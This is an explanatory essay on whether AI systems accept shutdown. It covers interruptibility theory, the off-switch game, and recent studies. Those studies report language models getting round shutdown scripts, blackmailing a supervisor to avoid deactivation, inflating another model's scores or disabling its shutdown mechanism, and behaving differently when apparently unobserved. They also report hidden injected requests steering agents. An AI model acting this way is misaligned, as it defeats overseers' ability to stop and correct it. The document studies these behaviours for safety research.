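Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of estimates. The entry $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. When an action earns a reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$, both algorithms move the entry a little way towards a target:

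$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action the agent takes next. Q-learning uses the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it.

Suppose the mug robot gets a reward of 10 for washing mugs in the kitchen and nothing for standing still there, and people interrupt it there half the time. Without discounting, Q-learning values entering the kitchen at 10, because it uses the value of the best action there, washing, even when the button forces the robot to stand still. Sarsa counts the forced stops, so its estimate settles at around 5. If the robot could instead get a reward of 7 for work in the corridor, only the Sarsa robot would learn to avoid the kitchen.

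This makes Q-learning safely interruptible. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that a safely interruptible agent, despite the interruptions, learns a policy that would collect the most reward if nobody ever interrupted it again. Sarsa doesn't have this property, although Orseau and Armstrong say a simple change would give it that property. They also prove that even an ideal agent, one too powerful for any computer to run, can be safely interruptible.

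The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. If the button stopped the robot every time it entered the kitchen, the robot would never discover what washing there is worth. A press therefore has to fail sometimes during training, with the chance of failure shrinking towards zero. In one schedule that the proof allows, a press works at step $t$ with probability

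$$1-\frac{c}{\log t},$$

where $c$ is at most 1. With $c$ at 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable but leaves the robot fewer chances to explore. This is tolerable in a simulation and much less so beside a real machine.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small test of this problem. On the way to its goal, an agent has to cross a tile where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted, which ends its run. It can first step on a button that disables the interruptions, but a safely interruptible agent leaves the button alone. According to the paper, policy gradient methods, like Sarsa, are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple change can sometimes make them so. This matters because developers commonly use policy gradient methods to train language models.

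Safe interruptibility removes one way an agent could learn to avoid shutdown. The agent learns as if nobody will interrupt it again, which doesn't teach it to value obeying an order. Orseau and Armstrong also build the button's effect into the agent, so the button works without anyone having to persuade the agent to stop. Their results don't show that a language model trained to stop when it reads a request would keep doing so in a new setting.

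### Giving the robot a reason to defer

A willingness to stop might carry over to new situations more reliably if it followed from the system's goal rather than from practice at obeying orders. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot's goal gives it a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can bypass the off-switch and act at once, propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off.

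Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth

$$0.6\times 10-0.4\times 20=-2.$$

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the person is a perfect judge, they will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth

$$0.6\times 10+0.4\times 0=6.$$

The robot waits and lets the person use its off-switch because their decision is information about what is good for them. It has no special attitude to the switch itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person judges perfectly, the robot never does worse by waiting than by acting immediately or switching itself off, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

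This works only if the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. If lightning switched the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth half as much as acting. One of the other two options, acting or switching itself off, would always be at least as good as waiting, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning.

Real people make mistakes, and a robot can be wrong about how much it knows. Suppose people make the wrong decision 5% of the time. A robot with the same beliefs as before should still wait. But if it wrongly believes that the action is certain to be worth +10, it will calculate that waiting has no benefit and a 5% chance of losing a good action.

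| The robot's belief | How often people err | Act at once | Wait | Switch itself off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.6, −20 with 0.4 | Never | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| +10 with probability 0.6, −20 with 0.4 | 5% | −2 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Certainly +10 | 5% | 10 | 9.5 | 0 |

The overconfident robot bypasses its off-switch because it expects to gain half a point. If the original odds were right, doing so actually lowers the expected payoff from 5.3 to −2. The robot can make this mistake without being completely certain. If $p$ is its probability that the action is good, acting is worth $30p-20$ and waiting is worth $10.5p-1$, so it stops waiting once $p$ exceeds about 97.4%. If people were wrong 20% of the time, it would stop waiting at about 89%.

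Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the person slightly more realistic by assuming that they err less when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its incentive to wait is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

The first part grows with the robot's uncertainty and with $\dot\pi$, which measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value. The second part is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled its best guess at random with probability $\Pr(C)$. When $\Delta$ is negative, the robot doesn't wait.

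A robot's willingness to shut down sometimes shouldn't hold in new situations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off-switch. Designers also can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. In the researchers' simulations, giving the robot more uncertainty than the evidence justified made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

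Ryan Carey criticised this approach in 2018, arguing that a system with inaccurate starting beliefs may ignore instructions. Carey and Everitt write that this undermines people's ability to correct important errors. The overconfident robot in the table is an example. People would most want to stop it when its beliefs are badly wrong, but those beliefs may give it a reason not to listen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, so the disagreement is mainly about how reassuring the result is. It is quite reassuring for a designer who already knows how to give a system well-calibrated uncertainty.

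The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off-switch, learn what the person wants from those sources and then decide for itself. A mug robot that could read the office's emails might have an incentive to do this even if its goal were correct.

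Goal misgeneralisation creates a more basic difficulty, because the off-switch game assumes the robot wants what is best for the person. A robot that values only clear desks doesn't have this reason to defer. Designers who rely on the game's result no longer have to train a robot to stop in every possible setting, but they do have to train it to care about people's preferences and to be suitably unsure of them, and either lesson could misgeneralise too.

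### Surviving a small change

If a system shuts down reliably in one setting, it may do so in a very similar one. Gunter and colleagues prove two results of this kind. In both, a system counts as safe if it ends up in a state it can't leave, such as being off.

Their first result covers policies that earn close to the most reward possible. Suppose that in the original setting, every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reaches shutdown in at most $N$ steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best possible reaches shutdown in at most $N+1$ steps on average. Two settings are similar if their states offer similar rewards and lead, with similar probabilities, to similar states.

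The result also requires that no state closely resemble shutdown without being shutdown, which rules out "playing dead". Suppose a software update gives the mug robot a sleep mode that is almost exactly like being off, except that the robot has a one in a thousand chance of waking at each step. The update hardly changes the setting by Gunter and colleagues' measure. But if waking up lets the robot earn more reward, the best policy may be to go to sleep instead of shutting down. Gunter and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small change of this kind can produce a setting in which no nearly optimal policy ever shuts down.

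Gunter and colleagues say that this first result does not avoid goal misgeneralisation. It requires a known reward function and a system that comes close to maximising it. If the system has learned some other goal, its designers may be measuring similarity using rewards the system isn't pursuing.

The second result needs no reward function, because it concerns a fixed policy, such as a finished language model. It represents each input by the numbers the model computes from it, so that inputs with similar meanings tend to lie close together. If the inputs move slightly, the probability that the system eventually shuts down can fall only so fast. For small enough changes, the fall per unit of change is less than

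$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)\lvert S_{\text{safe}}\rvert,$$

where $\lvert S_{\text{safe}}\rvert$ is the number of shutdown states and $\lambda$ is closer to 1 the longer the system tends to run before reaching one.

In the simplest case, a system has one running state and one shutdown state. If it stops after two steps on average, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the limit is 6, so a change of size 0.01 can lower the chance of shutdown by at most six percentage points. If it runs for 100 steps on average, $\lambda$ is 0.99 and the limit is 10,100. The change would then have to be smaller than about 0.000006 to guarantee the same maximum drop. The guarantee is therefore weakest for systems that work for a long time before anyone stops them, and people would most like to be sure about those systems.

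The definition of safety is also loose, because a system can resist for a while, do harm, and still count as safe if it shuts down in the end. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the permitted changes may be too small to matter in practice. They expect the second result to become harder to use as models improve, because a capable model may represent a test and a real task very differently even when the two look alike to people. Developers could at least measure that difference directly.

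### When more training makes the gap worse

The change from training to use is often not small, and further training can then widen the gap. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models in which this happens in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They used multiple-choice science questions unrelated to shutdown, but the mechanism could apply to shutdown too.

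Researchers trained the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a small language model, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused questions labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. The model then answered as each character about half the time. Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning on A questions alone, rewarding correct answers regardless of the character's name. After this, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

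The model could still answer the questions, which had not changed. Reinforcement learning had selected one of two existing patterns of behaviour, and that pattern included refusing B. Training on B had the opposite effect. The researchers repeated the experiment with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and accuracy under the untrained label fell to zero in every run.

In another experiment, the labels were years, and the model was a mixture of three characters. Each answered questions up to its own cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions made the 2025 character dominant, and further training on 2026 questions did the same for the 2026 character. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Barzdukas and colleagues call this "whack-a-mole", because each round of training fixed the latest failure and left the next one in place.

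The experiments used models designed to fail. None of the three characters answered 2027 questions, so there was no general habit of answering for reinforcement learning to select. A real model might well have a general habit of stopping when people ask. The experiments show that good results in training and bad results elsewhere can grow together, but not how often this happens when no one arranges it.

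Their mathematical model is more useful for the case where a general habit does exist. It treats a language model as a fixed set of policies, where policy $i$ has a share $w_i$ of the behaviour and earns an average reward $r_i$ in training. Each share depends on an adjustable score $\eta_i$, and a higher score means a larger share. Training changes the scores at the rate

$$\dot\eta_i=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

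where $\bar r$ is the average reward over the whole mixture.

Suppose a model starts with three policies. It uses a narrow policy of stopping only for orders in a familiar wording 50% of the time, a general policy of stopping for any order 30% of the time, and a policy of never stopping 20% of the time. Developers then train it on orders in the familiar wording, with a reward of 1 for stopping and 0 for carrying on, so the average reward starts at 0.8. Training initially raises the narrow policy's score at a rate of 0.10 and the general policy's at 0.06, and lowers the score of never stopping at 0.16. The model obeys more of its training orders as training continues, but the narrow policy's lead over the general one grows, although both earn full reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in their model, when two equally successful policies start with different shares and some other policy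 does worse, the more common one's lead always grows.

If the general habit starts ahead, the same rule helps the developers by increasing that habit's lead. Thorstad expects today's models to generalise sensibly, which amounts to betting that the general habit usually starts ahead. Developers can partly check this by giving the model unfamiliar orders before and during reinforcement learning. If the model becomes more likely to obey the practised orders but less likely to obey the unfamiliar ones, more of the same training will probably make things worse. Adding unfamiliar orders to the training would then give the general habit more reward than the narrow habits, at least those that the added orders expose.

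## Do current language models resist shutdown, and is a misgeneralised goal the reason?

Current language models usually stop when told to, but in some tests several models kept working, and a few interfered with the shutdown mechanism. A misgeneralised goal could explain part of this, but no experiment has yet shown that it does. Researchers have mostly varied the requests they give to trained models. To trace the behaviour to a misgeneralised goal, they would have to vary the training.

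### A maths test with a shutdown notice

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. As Thorstad describes the test, a model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it received a notice that running the command again would start a script to deactivate the model. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, which required getting round the script.

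The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the researchers had given the models a task and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they specified that shutdown came first even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4's rate fell to 67%. It fell to 2% when they gave shutdown priority "over literally any other instruction", though that would still be a high failure rate for an emergency stop.

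Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, built their own version of the test and eliminated the resistance. According to Thorstad, they strengthened the request by telling three leading models that the way to shut themselves down was to keep asking for the next problem. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

They mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a stricter measure of compliance than Schlatter and colleagues. Anything other than immediately asking for the next problem counted as non-compliance, even trying to save the answers so far. Gemini complied in 7% of runs with no advance instruction about shutdown, in 84% with instructions to allow shutdown, and in all 1,000 runs with instructions that clearly gave shutdown precedence over the maths. With these clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every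 run. Leaving the instructions unchanged but sending the shutdown notice after the model had handed in its answers also produced compliance in every run.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, the model whose resistance to shutdown had been hardest to reduce, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one. They also don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

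The two teams' results also differ on whether it matters that a shutdown is permanent. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn* reports that Palisade Research, the American group behind the maths test, saw more resistance when it told models "you will never run again". Rajamanoharan and Nanda threatened Gemini with deletion and saw no resistance. Both results could be right, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda made that threat alongside their clearest instructions. A permanent shutdown might increase resistance only when the instructions leave a model room to choose.

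### Interrupting ordinary work

A single test built around maths problems is weak evidence of how models behave in other work. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) tests models more broadly, using recordings of coding agents. The researchers cut a recording off partway, inserted a request to stop, and noted what the tested model did next. It could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm that it came from an authorised operator.

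The recordings came from three collections: SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, which contains real developers' sessions with coding agents. The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each and tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

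Models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. These are averages, and individual models differed widely. The first three columns of figures show non-compliance when the model could check the signature, and the next shows non-compliance on Terminal-Bench when there was no signature to check. The last column covers tests in which the researchers hid a request in data that the agent read while working, as an attacker might, so the agent should not have stopped.

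| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature | Stopped for hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
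| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Qwen and DeepSeek together produced more than three quarters of the non-compliance on Terminal-Bench. Grok 4.6 hardly resisted, although its predecessor Grok 4 had resisted the most in the maths test. xAI may have trained it differently, but differences between the tests could also explain the improvement.

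Without a signature, every model ignored requests more often in at least one of the two collections tested. Fable 5 went from never ignoring a request on Terminal-Bench to ignoring nearly a quarter of them. But the models that most readily obeyed genuine unsigned requests also tended to obey hidden ones. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden requests, so anyone able to slip a sentence into a file could usually have switched it off. Simply training a model to stop more often might make this worse. The comparison is a little rough because the genuine requests came in six wordings, while the hidden ones used only the wording that models were least likely to ignore in a genuine request.

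These rates are far below the 88% to 95% in the maths test, but the tests measure different things. In ShutdownMod, the model gets an explicit option to stop, and the researchers block any further work on the task, so nothing is switched off and there is no shutdown mechanism to tamper with. Some replies counted as non-compliant are also very mild. In 18.5% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but selected "postpone".

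The method also misses one serious kind of resistance, because an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown would get a perfect score.

### Blackmail, and models that protect other models

Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, gave models a chance to prevent a shutdown. In their best-known scenario, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a summary by Anthropic, Claude's developer, which reports that models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to do harm, but that there were no known cases in real use at the time.

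The scenario shows that a model can find a threat that might keep it running, and will sometimes make that threat. It can't show how often this would happen in an office, because the researchers gave the model the secret and the deadline and left it few other ways to avoid shutdown. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes later work at Google DeepMind that traced such behaviour largely to prompts stressing the importance of achieving the goal. When the researchers removed that language, which businesses hardly ever use, scheming and sabotage fell to almost nothing.

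That fits less well with another version of the blackmail scenario, in which Lynch and colleagues gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would share their goals. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about what would help the company, and distrust of the set-up. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their results may not conflict, but removing an explicit goal does not always remove the behaviour.

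In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would protect one another from shutdown. Kahn reports that they gave seven models jobs, such as grading another model's work, that would lead to the other model's shutdown if done honestly. Although nobody told the models to prevent the shutdown, all seven did so at significant rates, for example by inflating scores or disabling the shutdown mechanism. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials in which it had previously worked well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly and objected that the shutdown would be unethical.

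Models also treated their own shutdown differently when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average with another model present, and in 1% when it was alone. A study that tested models only alone would have missed most of this behaviour.

Researchers from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford gave groups of agents no task beyond exploring their surroundings, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026). Across 17 models, agents sabotaged the shutdown of another agent in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control runs. They did so more often when the shutdown looked final and when more agents were present. Forbidding sabotage helped only partly. Presenting shutdown as routine reduced sabotage considerably, and giving the agents an unrelated task stopped it almost entirely.

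These experiments involve another system's shutdown, so they don't directly measure whether a model obeys an order to stop. They matter most where companies use one AI agent to supervise another. But an agent told only to explore an environment whose most striking feature is a shutdown mechanism might well treat that mechanism as the point of the exercise. Sabotage nearly disappeared once the agents had other work, which is consistent with this explanation.

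*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach and tests whether a model's advice changes with its role. Each model said whether a company should replace its current AI system with a slightly better one, answering once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same performance figures both times. Some models recommended keeping the current system when they had that role and replacing it when they had the other. Thirteen of the 23 models each did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4.

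Migliarini and colleagues call this self-preservation bias, and models did invent drawbacks to switching when they had the role of the current system. But they also tended to favour themselves in the role of the replacement, which is not yet in use and so has nothing to preserve. Arguing for whichever side the prompt assigns, with no preference about the outcome, would produce the same pattern. The bias was largest when the two systems performed almost equally, where there was most room for argument. The models were also making a recommendation about an upgrade, not responding to a shutdown order.

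### Four explanations compared

Four explanations account for much of this behaviour, and they lead to different predictions. Training may have given models a drive to finish tasks. The instructions may have left it unclear whether the task or the shutdown took priority. A model may have treated the shutdown request as a possible forgery. Or it may have imitated how people or fictional machines behave when threatened with death or shutdown.

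| Explanation | Resistance should fall when | Resistance should persist when |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to finish tasks | The task is complete or no longer matters | The request is clear and genuine, but work remains |
| Ambiguous instructions | The instructions say which order takes precedence | The request is genuine, but nobody has said whether it outranks the task |
| Suspicion of forgery | The model can confirm who sent the request | The request is clear, but its source is unknown |
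| Imitation of stories | Shutdown is dull and routine | There is no task, but the situation resembles a familiar plot |

The maths test results fit a drive to finish tasks quite well, since models stopped without resisting once they had submitted their answers. In all three ShutdownMod collections, models complied most often when the request said that somebody had cancelled the task. Further evidence comes from agents that confirmed a request was genuine and then carried on, which accounted for 60.8% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat. Kimi, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because a finished fix was still "unsubmitted".

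On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last, and replies claiming that the work was nearly done also became more common. An agent that worked out how much it would lose by stopping should do the opposite and resist most when it has the most left to do. The SWE-bench pattern looks more like a tendency to finish work that seems nearly done, though on Terminal-Bench non-compliance peaked in the middle. The Stuttgart and Oxford results are even harder to explain as a calculation about lost work, since those agents had nothing to finish and giving them an unrelated task made them less likely to interfere.

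Ambiguous instructions explain the maths test nearly as well as a misgeneralised goal does. Both explanations predict compliance when the shutdown notice arrives after the last answer or a message cancels the task, because the orders don't conflict in either case. Their predictions differ when work remains and the instructions clearly put shutdown first. If ambiguity were the only cause, resistance should then vanish, as it did in GPT-5 and in the three models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested. Ambiguity alone doesn't explain the behaviour of Grok 4, which still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even at the expense of its task.

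ShutdownMod has a similar exception. One of its requests was to stop now and not continue with the task, which leaves little to interpret, but Qwen failed to comply in 18.2% of the SWE-chat tests. Other requests did confuse models. One combined a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, its allowance of text, with an order to stop at once. Kimi treated the warning as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

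A model that stops resisting shutdown when given a clearer instruction may still have a drive to finish its task, which the instruction outweighs. The instruction helps if someone can write it in advance, but a model with such a drive might resist again in a situation that the instruction doesn't cover.

The best evidence that models resist shutdown because they suspect the request is forged is that non-compliance rose when they couldn't check a signature. Suspicion of forgery was also the most common reason models gave on Terminal-Bench, appearing in 38.6% of non-compliant replies. But most of those replies came from Qwen, and the model rarely ran the signature check that would have shown whether the request was genuine. A model that was really trying to find out would presumably have run it.

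The runs without signatures are also weaker evidence than they look. Removing the signature took away a short reminder that had come with every request, so some models may have paid less attention to the requests. In 77% of the non-compliant replies in these runs, the agent kept working without choosing to postpone or refuse. The six requests were equally impossible to verify, but models ignored the budget warning in 31.1% of the Terminal-Bench runs and a message from a "human overseer" in only 3.1%. Suspicion would have to vary a great deal with the wording to explain that gap.

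Imitation has the least direct evidence of the explanations. An article in Fortune (2026) suggests that models which protect other models may have picked up the pattern from human writing, in which people protect loved ones and even strangers. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) reports that agents in the Stuttgart study, led by Thilo Hagendorff, used emotional language and spoke of murder. If models imitate stories, we would expect more sabotage when shutdown looks final and less when it looks routine. The blackmail scenario, which includes an affair and a deadline, also resembles the plot of a television drama.

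Imitation of stories about rebellious machines is a weaker explanation for undramatic cases, such as Qwen continuing to edit code after a developer asks it to stop. It also doesn't explain why the models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda threatened with deletion complied, since that threat should have been dramatic enough to prompt imitation. Nobody has tested the explanation properly by removing such stories from a model's training data and measuring how its behaviour changes.

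Some people would also attribute resistance to shutdown to a wish to survive. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* summarises a reply by the psychologist Peter J. Marshall, who compares a language model with a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger. The vacuum keeps itself running because its designers built that in, and nobody concludes that it wants to live. Marshall considers it an open question why some resistance remained under clear instructions. Potter and colleagues don't rule out a real preservation motive either, and Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know what causes the behaviour.

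No single explanation covers all the results. A drive to finish, combined with unclear priorities, seems enough to explain the maths test, with Grok 4 having a stronger drive or paying less attention to instructions. In ShutdownMod, models failed to comply because of a mixture of unfinished work, suspicion and misreading, though they gave no reason in over half of the cases of non-compliance on SWE-bench. The protection of other models needs a different explanation, because there was often no task that protecting them could have helped to complete.

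The reasons models give are also only a guide to why they act as they do. In ShutdownMod, a separate model sorted the replies into categories, and the researchers warn that these labels don't establish why an agent carried on. Migliarini and colleagues point out that training can produce a model that denies any self-preservation motive but still makes choices that favour its survival.

### Recognising a test

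A model that recognises a test may resist shutdown either more or less than it would in real use. It might comply because it has learned what evaluators want to see, or it might treat the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle and try to get around it.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda found signs that Gemini sometimes treated the shutdown message as part of a puzzle. They had a language model classify Gemini's written reasoning in the runs where it didn't comply, and checked a sample themselves. In 33% of those runs, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the message was part of the real challenge. When the instructions had mentioned shutdown in advance, there were fewer failures, but Gemini raised this possibility in 89% of them. A person in an escape room who is told that picking up the key will end the game might also look for a way round the rule. If Gemini treated the message this way,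 the maths test overestimates how much it would resist a real shutdown.

Kahn reports that Potter and colleagues found some models that graded another model accurately when they seemed to be under observation, but inflated its scores or copied its files when they seemed not to be. Tests that a model can recognise would miss behaviour like this.

ShutdownMod tries to make its tests harder to recognise by using real developers' sessions from SWE-chat. Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The SWE-chat sessions averaged 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 with it, while transcripts from the other two collections averaged about 0.95 or more with it. The same judges gave real transcripts from ordinary use an average of 0.81, so they rated the SWE-chat shutdown tests as no more artificial than real work. Because these ratings come from other models,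 they don't show whether Qwen or Kimi recognised a test, or whether that changed what they did.

### From harmless tasks to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will. He objects to the further step, from these experiments to the claim that future systems will resist when their actions are about to cause a catastrophe. His four reasons concern the maths test:

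1. Nothing in it would have caused a catastrophe, or even significant harm.
2. It was a single study of a single task.
3. Once the instructions were clearer, most of the problem lay with one model out of thirteen.
4. Further clarification removed the resistance in the models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested.

Newer work weakens the second reason, since ShutdownMod found some non-compliance in every model across three kinds of coding work. It partly supports the third, because a few models again accounted for most of the non-compliance. They were not the same ones as before, though, so earlier results are a poor guide to which models will resist in future. In studies of models protecting one another, the behaviour was much more widespread, but the researchers had built the scenarios to bring it out.

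The fourth reason is now less secure. Thorstad concludes that developers should make shutdown requests clear and explain the reasons for them, especially when a catastrophe is possible. In ShutdownMod, explanations helped only sometimes. Telling models that somebody had cancelled the task worked well, but telling them that an emergency had brought down a company's systems worked badly, with 6.1% non-compliance on Terminal-Bench and 7.4% for Kimi on SWE-chat. Most of the models that ignored the emergency request questioned whether it was authentic. An urgent warning about a catastrophe would resemble that request more than the cancellation, so models might doubt it too.

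These experiments don't refute his first reason. An agent that finishes a bug fix after an order to stop has done very little harm, and it might well stop if the stakes were high. The results are evidence that developers can't yet count on every model to stop when told, but they provide little evidence about what a model would do if carrying on would kill people.

### What is missing for a diagnosis of goal misgeneralisation

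The shutdown experiments show only how trained models behave, but diagnosing goal misgeneralisation also requires knowing whether the training reward was correct. Outsiders generally don't know what rewards OpenAI, xAI or Alibaba, which develops Qwen, used, or whether anyone interrupted the models during training.

In most of the experiments, the goal also came from the prompt. A model that keeps solving problems because a user asked it to is pursuing a goal the user really had, but it wrongly ranks that goal above an order to stop.

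That ranking could still come from training. Suppose a developer rewards a model for completing coding tasks, and nobody ever interrupts it. "Finish the task in the prompt" and "do what the user currently wants" then earn the same reward. A model that learned to finish the task would carry on after a request to stop, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But if users did interrupt the model in training and the developer still rewarded it for finishing, the fault would be reward misspecification. If the model missed the request, perhaps because it came in the middle of a long page of computer output, that would be a capability failure. Non-compliance rates alone don't distinguish between these three explanations.

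Models that protect other models may be another case of goal misgeneralisation. Potter and colleagues list an overgeneralised concept of harm from safety training as one possible explanation. If a developer rewards a model for refusing to harm people, and no training example separates people from things that resemble them, the model might learn to avoid harming either, including other models. This would fit Claude Haiku 4.5, which called shutting down another model harmful. However, Kahn notes that the written principles on which Anthropic trains Claude also describe the company's efforts to preserve its old models' weights, the numbers that make them up. If Claude learned from this that preserving models is good, it may have learned roughly what the document implied rather than misgeneralised.

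Langosco and colleagues' definition also requires that a goal explain the behaviour better than an aimless rule does. An agent that confirms a shutdown order is genuine and postpones it to submit a fix looks fairly goal-directed. But most non-compliant agents on SWE-bench ignored the order and issued the next command, and they could just have been continuing the pattern of the previous fifty commands.

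### A test that could settle it

A better experiment would vary the training and keep the shutdown request the same. Researchers could train several copies of one language model on the same coding tasks, varying when shutdown orders arrive during training and which behaviour earns reward after an order.

| Copy | Shutdown orders in training | What earns reward after an order |
|---|---|---|
| Late orders | Only when the task is nearly finished | Stopping |
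| Mixed orders | At any point in the task | Stopping |
| Faulty reward | At any point in the task | Finishing the task anyway |
| No orders | None | Does not apply |

The researchers would use a correct reward to train the late-orders and mixed-orders copies until both stopped every time during practice. The only difference would be that the late-orders copy could have earned its reward by learning to stop when the work was nearly done.

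All four copies would then face an identical request in new tasks, some of the time early in the work and some of the time late. It would carry a valid signature and come with an instruction that shutdown takes precedence, so neither forgery nor ambiguity could explain a difference between the copies. Because early orders might be harder for any model, the researchers should compare how much worse each copy does with them. Write $L$ for the late-orders copy's rate of non-compliance and $M$ for the mixed-orders copy's. The effect of the gap in training is

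$$(L_{\text{early}}-L_{\text{late}})-(M_{\text{early}}-M_{\text{late}}).$$

If the late-orders copy ignored 40% of early orders and 1% of late ones, and the mixed-orders copy ignored 3% and 1%, the effect would be 37 percentage points. Repeating the training from several random starting points would show whether the effect was due to chance.

The faulty-reward copy would show what reward misspecification looks like, and it should already ignore orders during training. The copy with no orders would show how much the original model contributes, including anything it has absorbed from stories.

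If the effect were large, the researchers would still need to check whether the late-orders copy had understood the early orders. They could ask it whether a valid order had arrived, and test whether further training with a handful of early orders was enough to make it stop. They would also need to check whether it had learned a goal or only a habit of carrying on, which they could do by telling it that another agent would complete the work after the shutdown. A model whose goal is a finished task should then stop, while one that had learned to keep itself running, or that carries on out of habit, should continue.

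Even a clear result would show only that this kind of training can produce the failure. To show that it explains Qwen's 11.7%, Qwen's developers would have to find the corresponding gap in their own training data, fill it, retrain the model and repeat the requests.

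## Can a system be made to accept shutdown whatever goal it has learned?

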